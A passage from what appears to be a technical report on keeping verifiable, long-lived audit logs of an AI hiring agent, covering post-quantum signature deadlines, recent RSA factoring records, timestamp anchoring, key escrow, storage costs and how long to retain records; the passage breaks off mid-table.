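*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan of NIST, the US standards institute, to first deprecate the old algorithms, meaning people may use them at their own risk, and later disallow them. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, notes that deprecation covers RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size, so a firm can't gain time by choosing a longer key. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026)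 gives the final date and the earlier milestones for federal agencies. The NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, sets stricter dates for systems that handle national security information.

| Date | What changes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From 2027 | New commercial products for US national security systems must support post-quantum algorithms | NSA |
| By 2030 | Older national security systems that cannot support them go out of use | NSA |
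| End of 2030 | EU member states should have moved high-risk uses | EU roadmap of June 2025 |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic curves | Ivezic |
| By 2031 | US federal agencies should use post-quantum signatures | EconoTimes |
| After 2035 | NIST disallows RSA and elliptic curves | EconoTimes |
| End of 2035 | EU member states should have moved medium-risk uses, as far as feasible | EU roadmap of June 2025 |

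The EU roadmap is not binding, and it uses "high-risk" to mean exposure to quantum attacks, not the AI Act's high-risk category. The American dates do not bind a French staffing firm either, but they still matter to it because software vendors and time-stamping authorities plan around them, and a lawyer in 2036 could cite them to challenge a proof that nobody had renewed.

These dates apply mainly to new signatures. NIST has usually let people keep verifying old signatures after banning new ones. A signature from 2028 would still pass verification in 2036, but it would be weaker evidence if someone could have forged it by then. The NSA calls this type of threat "trust now, exploit later".

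Nobody knows when a quantum computer will be able to forge signatures. In 2019 researchers estimated that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take 20 million noisy qubits, the error-prone basic units of such a machine. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an unofficial website that tracks attacks on RSA, now uses a 2025 estimate of under one million. It lists 21 as the largest number a real machine has factored with the relevant quantum method. The estimated requirement has fallen about twentyfold in six years without anyone building the machine, so a firm should treat the official dates as the latest it can rely on.

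### The factoring records of September 2026

Ordinary computers are also getting better at factoring large numbers, which threatens RSA keys. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. For more than six years, the largest such product factored was an 829-bit number. When SciTechDaily reported that result, it noted that keys in practical use should have at least 2,048 bits.

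Eric Lu of Cognition announced on 3 September 2026 that he had factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number (Cook 2026, *New RSA number factored*). On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude and published the two primes (Weis 2026, *RSA-896*). Scientific American first wrote that Lu seemed not to have used AI, but kjfriedo later credited graphics processors and AI agents for his result (*Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*).

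*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the 896-bit factoring record took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running continuously. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 2048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor. At the same efficiency, that would take around a trillion GPU-years. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) also concludes that 2048-bit RSA remains out of reach of ordinary computers.

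These records came from running known methods faster, so they threaten old, short keys but not the 2048-bit keys a firm would use today. A firm with archives from the 2000s may well have timestamps that rely on 1024-bit RSA, and it should renew them immediately if it still can.

Another result from that month may matter more for logs. Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026) summarises an Ars Technica report on a method of forging RSA signatures without factoring the key. According to the report, the method cuts the computing power an attacker needs by orders of magnitude. Someone forging log entries needs only valid signatures, so a key that nobody can factor may still be unsafe for signing logs.

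### Weaknesses that AI found but nobody has described

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had planned.

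On 2 December, the NSA (2026) had already urged operators of national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography, starting with an inventory of the signatures and other cryptography they rely on. Tsai (2026) collected reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat. *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes a separate joint statement that also denied an "immediate and widespread threat".

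If Prince is right, renewing ordinary timestamps by the official dates may not be enough. A renewal works only if it happens before anyone could have forged the old timestamp, and outsiders don't know when forgery became or will become possible. The companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. In 2036 an applicant's lawyer could argue that a well-resourced forger might have made an RSA timestamp dated 2027 at any time since then. The firm's best answer would be a second proof, made on the same day as the timestamp, that uses neither RSA nor elliptic curves.

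Another AI-found result is a quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind one of the replacements, NIST's main post-quantum signature, ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, examined it in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (30 November 2026). The group found that the attack currently needs vastly more computation against the standards than earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. The group expects the attack to improve. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the result does not break these schemes.

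The CIRG recommends going ahead with the transition, choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes with different foundations, and making each scheme easy to replace. For a log, this could mean using both a timestamp from an authority that signs with ML-DSA and an anchor that needs no signature.

### Why hashes age more slowly than signatures

A published digest has no key to steal or certificate to expire. Surety, the company that grew out of Haber and Stornetta's work, has printed a digest in the New York Times since 1995. Checking a record against it requires the newspaper issue, the digests that link the record to the printed one, and a hash function that is still sound. If a firm's only anchor is a signed receipt from an outside party, that receipt ages like any other signature.

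Hash functions also resist quantum computers better than RSA and elliptic curves, whose underlying problems a quantum computer could solve outright. For SHA-256, the best known general quantum method reduces the search for an input with a given digest from about 2^256 steps to about 2^128 (3.4 × 10^38), which is still far beyond any machine.

Hash functions have so far tended to fail gradually. Cryptographers described a theoretical attack on SHA-1 in 2005, and twelve years later researchers produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. This was a collision attack, in which the attacker chooses both files. To change an old log undetected, an attacker would need to find a second input that matches a digest already on record, which is much harder. Nobody has published a practical way to do that, even for SHA-1.

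A firm that plans ahead could exploit a collision, though. It chooses the salts and drafts the emails, so it could prepare a polite email and a discriminatory one with the same digest, anchor that digest, and show a court whichever email suited it. The hash function therefore has to resist collisions on the day of the anchor. After that day, the firm would have to find a second email that matches the digest already anchored, which is harder, so the old anchor usually remains good evidence for some years after the first collisions are found.

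Nothing in the December disclosures suggests a weakness in SHA-256. NIST's post-quantum standards include SLH-DSA, a signature scheme built entirely from hash functions, and some versions use SHA-256. If the new weaknesses do not affect SLH-DSA, they probably do not lie in SHA-256, although SLH-DSA does not depend on collision resistance in the way an anchor does.

### Public logs that close every year

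Some anchors disappear on schedule. Operators of Certificate Transparency logs divide them into shards by the expiry date of the website certificates they hold, so one shard might accept only certificates that expire in 2027. Once those have all expired, the operator stops accepting entries and later switches the shard off. This keeps each log to a manageable size, and browsers have no use for expired certificates. Sigstore also freezes its public log from time to time and starts a new one.

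An investigator starts examining an agent's log long after the event. If the staffing firm anchors its roots in a public log, it should immediately download the proof that its root is in the public log, the public log's signed root, and the public key for checking that signature. An outsider can then still check the entry after the shard has gone, but can no longer retrieve the public log's other entries or compare its history with other people's copies. If the public log showed different versions to different readers, investigators might never find out after it closed unless someone had kept a copy.

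### Who has to survive for the proof to hold

The firm can look after its proofs itself, pay a preservation service or use a blockchain. The most important difference is who still has to be around in 2038:

| Arrangement | Who must survive | What happens if the firm closes |
|---|---|---|
| The firm collects and renews its own timestamps | The firm, or someone who takes over its proofs | Nobody renews, and the proof lapses with the latest timestamp |
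| EU qualified preservation service | The provider or a successor | The provider can go on renewing if someone pays |
| Root on a public blockchain | Enough independent copies of the chain | The root remains, but the record and its Merkle path may be lost |

**Doing it alone** costs least, but it relies on someone at the firm noticing in 2033 that a certificate has six months left. The time-stamping authority doesn't have to stay in business if the firm has saved the authority's certificates. EU countries publish lists of approved trust services that include each service's past status, so an outsider can confirm years later that a closed authority had approval in March 2028.

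**A qualified preservation service** is a company approved under eIDAS to keep electronic signatures and seals valid after their technology becomes outdated. It monitors the algorithms and renews the proofs for its customers. It must have a plan for closing down, which an ordinary vendor may not have. Some services store the documents, while others accept only digests. A digest-only service never receives a CV, but it can't renew a hash tree unless the firm computes the new digests. Only the types of service listed in the regulation give the firm the legal presumptions described earlier, so the firm should check which type the provider is approved for.

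Bindschaedler and colleagues compared anchoring methods and found that a blockchain's one clear advantage is that the parties don't have to agree on an intermediary in advance. A time-stamping authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for two companies that have already agreed on an auditor. The researchers compared the methods only on paper and did not test the alternatives.

Their prototype, the Agent Flight Recorder, took about 48 microseconds per event at the median, mostly for hashing and linking. The staffing firm's 100,000 daily records would need about five seconds of computing. One event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the program had to close a batch and sign a transaction. A real system could do this in the background. At the team's assumed fees, anchoring a single root each day would cost about $2,500 a year on Ethereum, or less than a dollar on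 a cheaper network built on top of it.

Many of the cheaper networks rely on one operator to order transactions. If that operator has an outage, new anchors are delayed but old ones are not undone. The firm can also cause a delay by holding back an anchor until it has altered the log, so someone outside the firm should check that anchors arrive on time. The firm must also publish in advance which account on the chain belongs to it. Otherwise it could keep two accounts with different histories and present whichever one suited it.

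Ethereum's participants sign with elliptic-curve cryptography. If that cryptography is broken, forgers could write new entries, and people might have to rely on copies of the chain from before the break to settle which history is real. Those copies would still contain older anchors.

Under all three arrangements, the records themselves must also remain available if the firm closes. The firm could deposit the log rows and Merkle paths, which contain no names, with its auditor or an archive every quarter.

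For a log that has to last ten years, the best choice is probably to put two kinds of proof on each daily root, a qualified timestamp for its weight in court and an anchor that depends only on a hash function. A forger would have to defeat both, and if one failed, the firm would have time to replace it while the other still held.

### Lost decryption keys

One failed disk in the key store could make every payload unreadable, even if the firm had looked after its proofs well. In the design from the previous section, the firm creates 4,000 keys a day, or nearly 1.5 million a year, which is too many to print and keep in a safe.

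The firm can encrypt all of them under one master key and leave a copy of that key in escrow with an outside party for emergencies. To avoid trusting one party with the whole key, the firm can split it into five parts, any three of which can rebuild it, and give them to its lawyer, its auditor, a bank and two directors. The firm could then still rebuild the key if two of these holders lost their parts or fell out with it.

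The escrow holders should have only the master key, not copies of the 1.5 million keys. The firm can then erase an applicant's data by deleting her key from the store and letting the store's backups expire. If the holders had copies of those keys, each erasure would need their cooperation. The firm should never put its signing key in escrow, because a lost signing key is easy to replace and every extra copy makes it easier for someone to forge entries.

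Encryption also weakens over time. If the firm protects its master key with RSA and someone copies the backups today, that person may be able to read the CVs in 2036, including those the firm believes it has erased. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

The staffing firm will eventually have to re-encrypt its payloads with a newer algorithm or key. Gondrom and colleagues warn that this invalidates any proof that covers the encrypted data, because changing even one bit of that data breaks the proof. A digest of encrypted data may also fail to prove what the readable text was, since someone might choose a different key that decrypts the same data to different text. The firm avoids both problems by hashing the salt and the readable payload before encrypting them.

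### Signs that a proof is failing

A proof can fail without any error message, because nothing in the daily running of an agent depends on a timestamp from 2028. These signs should prompt the firm to act:

- A certificate behind the latest timestamps expires within a year, and nobody has a date for the renewal.
- An authority or public log announces that it will close, or its status on an official list changes.
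- A standards body deprecates an algorithm the proofs rely on, or vendors replace it much earlier than they had planned.
- The log mentions a key number for which the firm can't find a public key and certificate.
- The daily anchors show a gap, or one arrived days late.
- An outsider with only the firm's exported files cannot check a record from each past year.
- Old payloads fail to decrypt, even if only a few do.
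- The person who knew how to run the renewal has left.

When an anchor is late, the firm needs to explain the delay that day, because three years later it will probably be unable to show whether the cause was a network fault or an employee trying to hide something.

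## What storage and search cost

Storing every action record for ten years would cost the staffing firm about $1,840 at current public prices. Searching, reading and managing the records can cost many times as much, so a firm that shortens its retention period to save disk space usually saves little money.

### Ten years of records

Suppose the agent produces 100,000 records a day, each with 4 KB of payload (about 700 words) and 200 bytes of proof. The proof could consist of two 32-byte digests, a 64-byte elliptic-curve signature, and 72 bytes for the time, tool and identifiers. The firm then adds 400 MB of payload and 20 MB of proof a day.

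Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists hourly rates that come to about $0.02 per GB a month for ordinary storage in one region and $0.0012 for archive storage. If the firm starts with nothing and deletes nothing for ten years, it stores 730 GB of payload on average:

```
730 GB × 120 months × $0.02 = $1,752
```

| | Payload | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Added each year | 146 GB | 7.3 GB |
| Stored after ten years | 1,460 GB | 73 GB |
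| Ten-year cost, ordinary storage | $1,752 | $88 |
| Ten-year cost, archive storage | $105 | $5 |
| Fee for reading everything once from the archive | $73 | $4 |
| Fee for sending everything once over the internet | $175 | $9 |

The archive prices are for a firm that puts each day's records in one file. Google charges $0.05 for every 1,000 files written to archive storage, so 365 daily files cost about two cents a year. If the firm saved every action as a separate file, it would write 36.5 million files a year and pay $1,825.

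AWS's *Amazon S3* describes a different charge with a similar effect. In two of its archive classes, AWS bills an extra 40 KB for each file, including 8 KB at the ordinary storage rate. Those 8 KB are twice the size of each of the firm's records, so archiving the records one by one would cost more than leaving them in ordinary storage.

Loophold's *Rising fees could undermine cloud budgets* (2026) cites a survey in which fees made up half of companies' cloud storage bills, though the survey came from Wasabi, which sells storage.

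Daily files make it harder to erase one applicant's data because the firm would have to rewrite the whole file. It would also have to pay for the rest of the old file's minimum storage period, which is 365 days in Google's archive class. If the firm encrypts each application with separate keys, it can destroy those keys immediately and leave the encrypted text in place until it deletes the day's file.

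### Storage prices rose in 2026

Hard drives and solid-state drives had both doubled in price by September because of demand from AI data centres, according to Shanklin (2026, *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*). Disrupted helium supplies could push prices higher (Loynds, 2026, *Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled*). Firms that buy their own equipment already pay more, as NetApp has raised its prices for hard-drive systems by up to 40% (Kovar, 2026, *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent*).

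Cloud prices have risen less:

- Backblaze raised its storage price in May, from $6 to $6.95 per terabyte a month.
- Wasabi has charged $7.99 per terabyte since July. Wasabi blames the costs of hardware, energy and data centres.
- Cloudflare's *Updates to R2 pricing in 2027* (2026) announces an increase from $15 to $18.50 per terabyte.
- Google did not raise its prices generally, according to Blanco (2026), in *Precios de Google Cloud en 2026*, but nearly doubled some network charges.

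Nobody can predict storage prices for 2036, but even if Google doubled its ordinary rate immediately, the firm's ten-year bill for storing payloads would rise only to about $3,500.

### One signature a day or 100,000

Post-quantum signatures are much larger than the 64-byte signature assumed above. ML-DSA-65, the middle of the three strengths of NIST's ML-DSA, takes 3,309 bytes. The firm could sign every action or sign only the Merkle root of each day's records:

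| | Sign every action | Sign one daily root |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures per day | 331 MB | 3,309 bytes |
| Signatures per year | 121 GB | 1.2 MB |
| Needed to prove one action | 3,309 bytes | 3,853 bytes |

The 3,853 bytes are the signature plus 17 Merkle digests. The firm doesn't have to store the digests for every record because it can recompute them from the day's log when someone asks.

Signing every action would add about $1,450 to the ten-year bill for ordinary storage. The firm could afford that, but it would also have 36.5 million signatures a year to maintain instead of 365. At the highest strength, each signature would be 4,627 bytes, and the signatures would take up more space than the payloads.

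If the firm signed a root every minute, someone would have less time to alter a record before it was signed, and the signatures would take up less than 5 MB a day. Each root would cover about 70 records, so proving one action would take only seven digests.

### How large agent records are in practice

At the assumed 4 KB per action, an application with 50 actions takes 200 KB. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured the data left on disk by an agent that prepared price quotes for a supply-chain business. The median task left 715 KB, but one in ten left 81 MB or more. One task left 131 MB after producing only 2.6 MB of documents for the user.

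The average size matters more than the median for a storage budget, because a few huge tasks take up most of the space. The operator reported about 56 GB from roughly 1,000 rounds of work, an average of 56 MB a round. If the staffing firm's applications were that large, the firm would add 41 TB a year, and ten years of ordinary storage would cost about $490,000 instead of $1,752. Archive storage for the same data would cost about $29,000.

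One quoting system is weak evidence of how much storage a recruitment agent would use, and those 56 GB include files that an investigator might not need. The staffing firm should record its own agent for a few weeks and use the average size in its budget.

Repetition accounts for much of the volume. If the software adds only the new 4 KB at each of 50 steps, it stores 200 KB. If it saves the whole history again at every step, it stores

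```
4 KB × (1 + 2 + ... + 50) = 5,100 KB
```

which is about 25 times as much. Yu and colleagues had agents read the same 2 KB status file 200 times. LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, left 323 MB, while some others left between 1.4 and 36.4 MB.

### Searching, reading and looking after the records

The firm needs an index to find one applicant's 50 records among tens of millions. A list of record numbers, dates and file positions would take perhaps 50 bytes per record, or less than 2 GB a year. This index would let the firm answer a complaint from a named person, but not find every case in which the agent treated a career break as a weakness.

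To search records by meaning, the firm can use a model to turn each one into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. A typical vector in AWS's price examples has 1,024 numbers and takes 4 KB, as much space as the record itself. Storing the vectors for 18 months of records would cost about $155 a year, three times as much as storing the payloads. Computing the vectors would cost extra. The index can also reveal personal data, so when the firm erases a record, it has to delete the vector too.

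Search is also more exposed to rising hardware prices than archiving. Fast indexes usually run on solid-state drives, which cost far more than hard drives (Tom's Hardware, *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*). The servers that run the searches have also become more expensive. *Grand prix* (Sayer, 2026) reports that OVHcloud, a French provider, raised some prices by as much as 87%.

Having a language model read the records costs far more than indexing them. A year's payload is about 36.5 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, at four bytes each. At $1 per million tokens, reading it all once would cost $36,500, about 100 times the cost of keeping it in ordinary storage for ten years. METR's investigators spent about $400,000 in computing credits on AI reading at OpenAI, more than 200 times the staffing firm's ten-year storage bill.

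Having people read the records is also expensive. A lawyer would need more than two hours to read the 200 KB of records for one application. At $300 an hour, reading the records for three applications would cost more than storing all of the firm's records for ten years.

**Staff time** costs money even in years when nobody complains. Someone has to approve requests to open the records, remove access when employees leave, renew timestamps and test whether old files still open. If an engineer who costs $500 a day spends one day a month on this, the firm pays $6,000 a year.

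### A large AI company

Suppose an AI company runs a million agent tasks a day, each with 1,000 recorded actions. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, estimate that the chained log alone would take about half a terabyte a day at this scale, using 512 bytes per event. With the same 4 KB of payload per action as before, all the staffing firm's payload figures grow 10,000-fold:

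| | Staffing firm | Large AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Payload per year | 146 GB | 1.46 million GB |
| Ten years, ordinary storage | $1,752 | $17.5 million |
| Ten years, archive storage | $105 | $1.05 million |
| Reading one year's payload once | $36,500 | $365 million |

If each task instead produced 56 MB, as in the quoting system, every figure for the large company would be 14 times higher. A company this size would probably negotiate a discount or run its own storage, so the list prices are best read as upper limits.

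At this scale, a company has a financial reason to delete payloads. Signing every action with ML-DSA-65 would add another 3.3 TB a day, almost as much as the payloads themselves. If one root covered all the day's records instead, each proof would need only 30 digests.

A company may be able to afford to store all its records but not to have a model read them all. If a cheap first search picked out 2% of the records for a model to read, roughly the share in Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts, reading a year's payload would cost about $7 million instead of $365 million. However, the model would not read any records that the first search missed.

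### What each saving removes from an investigation

**Compression** loses no information if the firm can restore the exact original. Agent records compress well because they are repetitive. In the main tests by Yu and colleagues, each framework's files shrank by an average factor of between 14 and 136. The firm has to compress payloads before encrypting them, because encrypted data hardly compresses. It should compute the digest from the original text before doing either.

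The firm can also store each repeated passage once and replace the other copies with references. In the same study, this made the files 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller, and all 310 restored files passed the researchers' checks. But if two applicants' records refer to the same stored passage, the firm can't delete it for one without damaging the other's record, so it should remove repetition only within a single application.

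A record's size is a poor guide to its value. In one test, LangGraph kept 5.1 MB per task and the OpenAI Agents SDK kept 0.33 MB, yet the researchers could rebuild the exact conversation history from either. CrewAI kept almost the same amount as the OpenAI SDK, but its files did not show what the model had received at each step. Most of the frameworks also left the system prompt out of their files, so the firm has to save it separately.

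Replacing old transcripts with model-written summaries also saves space, but the firm cannot then recover the originals. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which software that condensed an agent's history kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average. A summary might therefore omit the instruction that the agent disobeyed.

**Storage tiers** leave the evidence intact but make it more expensive to read. Suppose the firm keeps 18 months of payloads, or 219 GB, and searches all of them for bias every quarter:

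| Google Cloud class | Storage per GB a month | Reading 1 GB | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $0.02 | Free | $53 |
| Nearline | $0.01 | $0.01 | $35 |
| Coldline | $0.004 | $0.02 | $28 |
| Archive | $0.0012 | $0.05 | $47 |

The archive class has the lowest storage price, but the fees for reading records every quarter cancel most of the saving. This class suits old proofs and decision records that the firm rarely opens. A larger firm should also check that the reading fee doesn't discourage staff from searching at all.

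**Dropping debug data** early can remove evidence of what caused an incident. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends keeping debug logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. These periods may suit ordinary software, but an agent's debug log may be the only record of its reasoning text, intermediate prompts and tool errors. On both discovery curves with a two-month median, more than 80% of incidents remain undiscovered after 14 days. The firm should sort this material by its content, not by the label its software gives it, and delete only data such as performance measurements early.

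AWS also advises against logging only errors, which would leave out an unfair rejection if every step ran normally.

**Sampling** saves the most space and removes the most evidence. If the firm keeps payloads for a random 10% of applications, it saves nearly $1,600 over ten years, but it has only a one in ten chance of holding the payloads of any particular applicant who complains. A sample works better for faults that affect many people:

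| Applicants affected | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | More than 99.9% |

A firm that keeps only a sample of its records should sample whole applications. If it instead kept a random 10% of all actions, it would have about five of the 50 records for each applicant, and almost certainly no complete application.

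## Setting the schedule and testing it

To decide how long to keep its action records, the staffing firm has to weigh the chance that someone will need an old record against the risk of holding personal data about hundreds of thousands of people. Storage is too cheap to be a deciding factor. Researchers, engineers and software vendors have proposed quite different ways to weigh the need for old records against the privacy risk.

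### Four positions on how long to keep records

**A short default, extended when something looks wrong.** Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation is needed. Nobody will ever ask about most records, so this approach exposes the fewest people for the shortest time. But an extension can save only records that still exist when someone becomes suspicious. On the two discovery curves with a two-month median, if the firm deleted records after 30 days, it would still have the record of the original action for only 12 or 13 of 40 incidents caused by the agent. Ezell and colleagues partly address this problem by suggesting longer storage from the start for riskier uses. They also suggest that providers restrict which customers can opt out of storage entirely, which could reduce misuse.

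One argument for keeping records for a long time is that harm can be delayed and diffuse. This argument goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which describes a hypothetical company that tells an agent to keep finding and hiring the people who will contribute most in the long term. The agent screens CVs, interviews candidates, decides whom to hire and later analyses their performance. Bias in such an agent could be hard to identify and could become entrenched. The worst effects might appear only when someone compares the use of hiring agents across many companies. Chan and colleagues conclude that finding such harm may require tracking the use of agents over a long time.

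To find a pattern across thousands of applicants, an investigator mainly needs a few fields for each one, such as the score, the criteria and the outcome, rather than every document and every copy of a CV. But nobody knows in advance which fields will matter. For example, a table that contains only scores would not show a bias against career breaks.

Kühlewind and Birkholz want future record formats to let a public log hold only a hash of a conversation, while the content stays elsewhere under the operator's control. The operator could then erase the text early and keep the hash as proof, which would remove most of the privacy risk. But the hash alone would seldom show what an email said.

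Keeping every record for the same long period is easy to apply, because staff cannot put a record in the wrong category and nobody has to predict which records will matter. But if the staffing firm kept everything for ten years, a thief who opened the archive would find about 7.3 million applications, compared with 1.1 million if the firm kept payloads for 18 months. The GDPR would also require the firm to justify keeping each kind of data that long.

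*Control 1.7*, a guide to logging Microsoft's Copilot and agents, recommends a separate retention period for each class of record, even in finance, where the law requires long periods. It gives three years for brokers' communications, five for records under a US commodity-trading rule and six for accounts. It adds that Microsoft's option to keep audit logs for ten years does not by itself satisfy the SEC's rule on preserving records.

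The staffing firm's best choice is to combine short-lived payloads and long-lived digests with a compact record of each decision. That record would hold the fields an investigator is most likely to need to look for slow, widespread harm.

### What the drafts and Microsoft's toolkit prescribe

Several engineers have proposed formats for agent records through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. In the draft *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) recommends keeping records for at least 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others, counted from the end of the agent's session. The longer period allows for audits and investigations. Sharif cites Article 12 of the AI Act for the six-month minimum, but it is in Articles 19 and 26. The draft's August revision also still gives August 2026 as the date the logging duty takes effect.

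Sharif's 12-month retention period applies mostly to digests, because the format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records. A company that needs them for debugging must store them in a separate system, for which the draft sets no retention period. A company could therefore follow the draft exactly and have nothing readable to give an investigator.

When a company erases a record, Sharif's format replaces it with a stub called a tombstone. The next record's chain value no longer matches the stub, so the stub carries the erased record's digest, and the checker accepts the mismatch. The staffing firm doesn't need this exception because its chain covers only digests and other fields that it never erases separately. Sharif's optional fingerprint of the erased content lacks a secret salt, so someone could guess the content and check the guess against the fingerprint.

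*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) also recommends at least 12 months, after comparing existing rules. That minimum would meet the payment card industry's standard, which requires 12 months of logs, with three months immediately available. It would not meet the requirements of the US programme for federal cloud services, which are 12 months in active storage and another 18 in cold storage.

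Emirdag's draft includes retention labels of one, three, five and seven years, but they are only informational. The independent custodian may not delete a record it has admitted, but the draft leaves erasure to the custodian's own procedures. It is unclear what should happen to a record with a one-year label when the year ends. Kühlewind and Birkholz set no retention period and leave that to later guidance.

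None of these drafts is an agreed standard, and any engineer can submit one. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a session that could have led to a working group on auditing agents, but the IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026.

Microsoft's *Record Retention Policy for AI Governance Artifacts* gives a fuller schedule. It is part of the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, software for controlling agents and logging what they do.

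| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Traces, metrics and snapshots of a session | 90 days |
| Audit log entries, policy decisions and approvals | 3 years |
| Incident reports | 5 years |
| Agent identities and versions of the policies | The agent's lifetime plus 3 years |
| Impact assessments | The agent's lifetime plus 5 years |

Microsoft bases the three years mainly on Colorado's AI Act, but the bill number it cites, SB 21-169, belongs to a 2021 insurance law. The AI Act was SB 24-205, and Colorado replaced it before it took effect, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

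Colorado's new law retains the three-year period. Employers must keep the records they need to show compliance for at least three years after each consequential decision, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. A company in Colorado can therefore keep Microsoft's three-year period but should correct the citation. A French firm needs its own reason to keep logs that long.

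Two of Microsoft's recommended retention periods may be too short. On the two discovery curves, 35% to 40% of incidents would be discovered only after traces and session snapshots had been deleted. Microsoft also recommends keeping the record of each deletion for one year. If the log's proofs last ten years, an auditor in year five could not tell a scheduled deletion from a suspicious gap.

### A rule for choosing the period

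A firm can set each period by asking whether the records are worth keeping for another month. It should keep a year's worth of records in one tier, such as payloads or digests, for as long as

```
N × V × f(t) > C
```

- N is the number of incidents the firm expects in that year's records.
- V is what the records are worth to the firm when someone discovers an incident.
- f(t) is the chance that someone first discovers a given incident in a particular month, when the records are t months old.
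- C is the monthly cost of holding that year's records, including the privacy risk.

The left side is the expected benefit of having the records that month. For the two discovery curves, f(t) is:

```
Exponential:    f(t) = 0.347 × 0.5^(t/2)
Heavy-tailed:   f(t) = 0.5 / (1 + t/2)^2
```

The values of N, V and C below are invented. Suppose a year's payloads contain four incidents, and having the payloads saves the firm €30,000 per incident by shortening the investigation and helping it find everyone affected. Holding the payloads costs €300 a month, of which about €3 is storage, €47 is staff time and €250 is privacy risk. The privacy figure assumes a one in 10,000 chance each month of a leak that would cost €2.5 million.

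| Age of the records | Expected benefit that month, exponential | Expected benefit that month, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | €5,199 | €3,750 |
| 12 months | €650 | €1,224 |
| 18 months | €81 | €600 |
| 24 months | €10 | €355 |
| 30 months | €1 | €234 |

The benefit falls below €300 after about 14 months on the exponential curve and 26 months on the heavy-tailed one. To find the second figure exactly, the firm divides C by N × V and solves for t:

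```
0.5 / (1 + t/2)^2 = 300 / 120,000 = 0.0025
      (1 + t/2)^2 = 200
                t = 26.3 months
```

Digests are worth less to an investigator but cost much less to hold. With V at €5,000 and C at €5, the firm should keep them for about 87 months on the heavy-tailed curve and 21 on the exponential one.

**What moves the answer.** Only the ratio of N × V to C matters, so doubling the value of the records has the same effect as halving the cost of holding them. These are the results for payloads when the firm changes one number:

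| Change | Exponential | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| None (V = €30,000, C = €300) | 14 months | 26 months |
| V doubles to €60,000 | 16 months | 38 months |
| V rises to €300,000 | 21 months | 87 months |
| C doubles to €600 | 12 months | 18 months |
| C falls to €100 | 17 months | 47 months |

Doubling V adds only two months on the exponential curve, so a poor estimate of V changes the result little, but it adds a year on the heavy-tailed curve. The firm can also lower C by protecting its records better, which justifies keeping them for longer. If it stored fewer copies of each CV and so halved the cost of a leak, C would fall to €175 and the heavy-tailed result would rise to 35 months.

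The law can lengthen or shorten the period that the rule gives. If C were €6,000, the rule would give between four and six months, depending on the curve, but a firm whose agent falls under the AI Act's log duties would still have to keep the required entries for at least six months. Under data protection law, a firm cannot keep identifiable CVs for 87 months just because it values them highly, since it must also show that it needs them for a stated purpose.

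The rule also includes only the records' value to the firm. V leaves out the loss to an applicant who can't prove discrimination because the firm deleted the evidence. A firm that expects its records to help the other side might even set V below zero. Someone outside the team that runs the agent should therefore approve the estimates, and regulators have a reason to set minimum periods.

### Why 18 months for payloads

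The rule gives 26 months on the more realistic, heavy-tailed curve, but it assumes that a payload is worth as much in its second year as in its first. If the provider withdraws the model after a year, nobody can re-run a case. If this halves V to €15,000, the rule gives 18 months on the same curve.

The firm may also be wrong about the curve. This table shows how much worse off it would be than with the best period for the true curve, per year of records, if V stays at €30,000:

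| Period the firm chooses | Extra cost if lags are exponential | Extra cost if lags are heavy-tailed |
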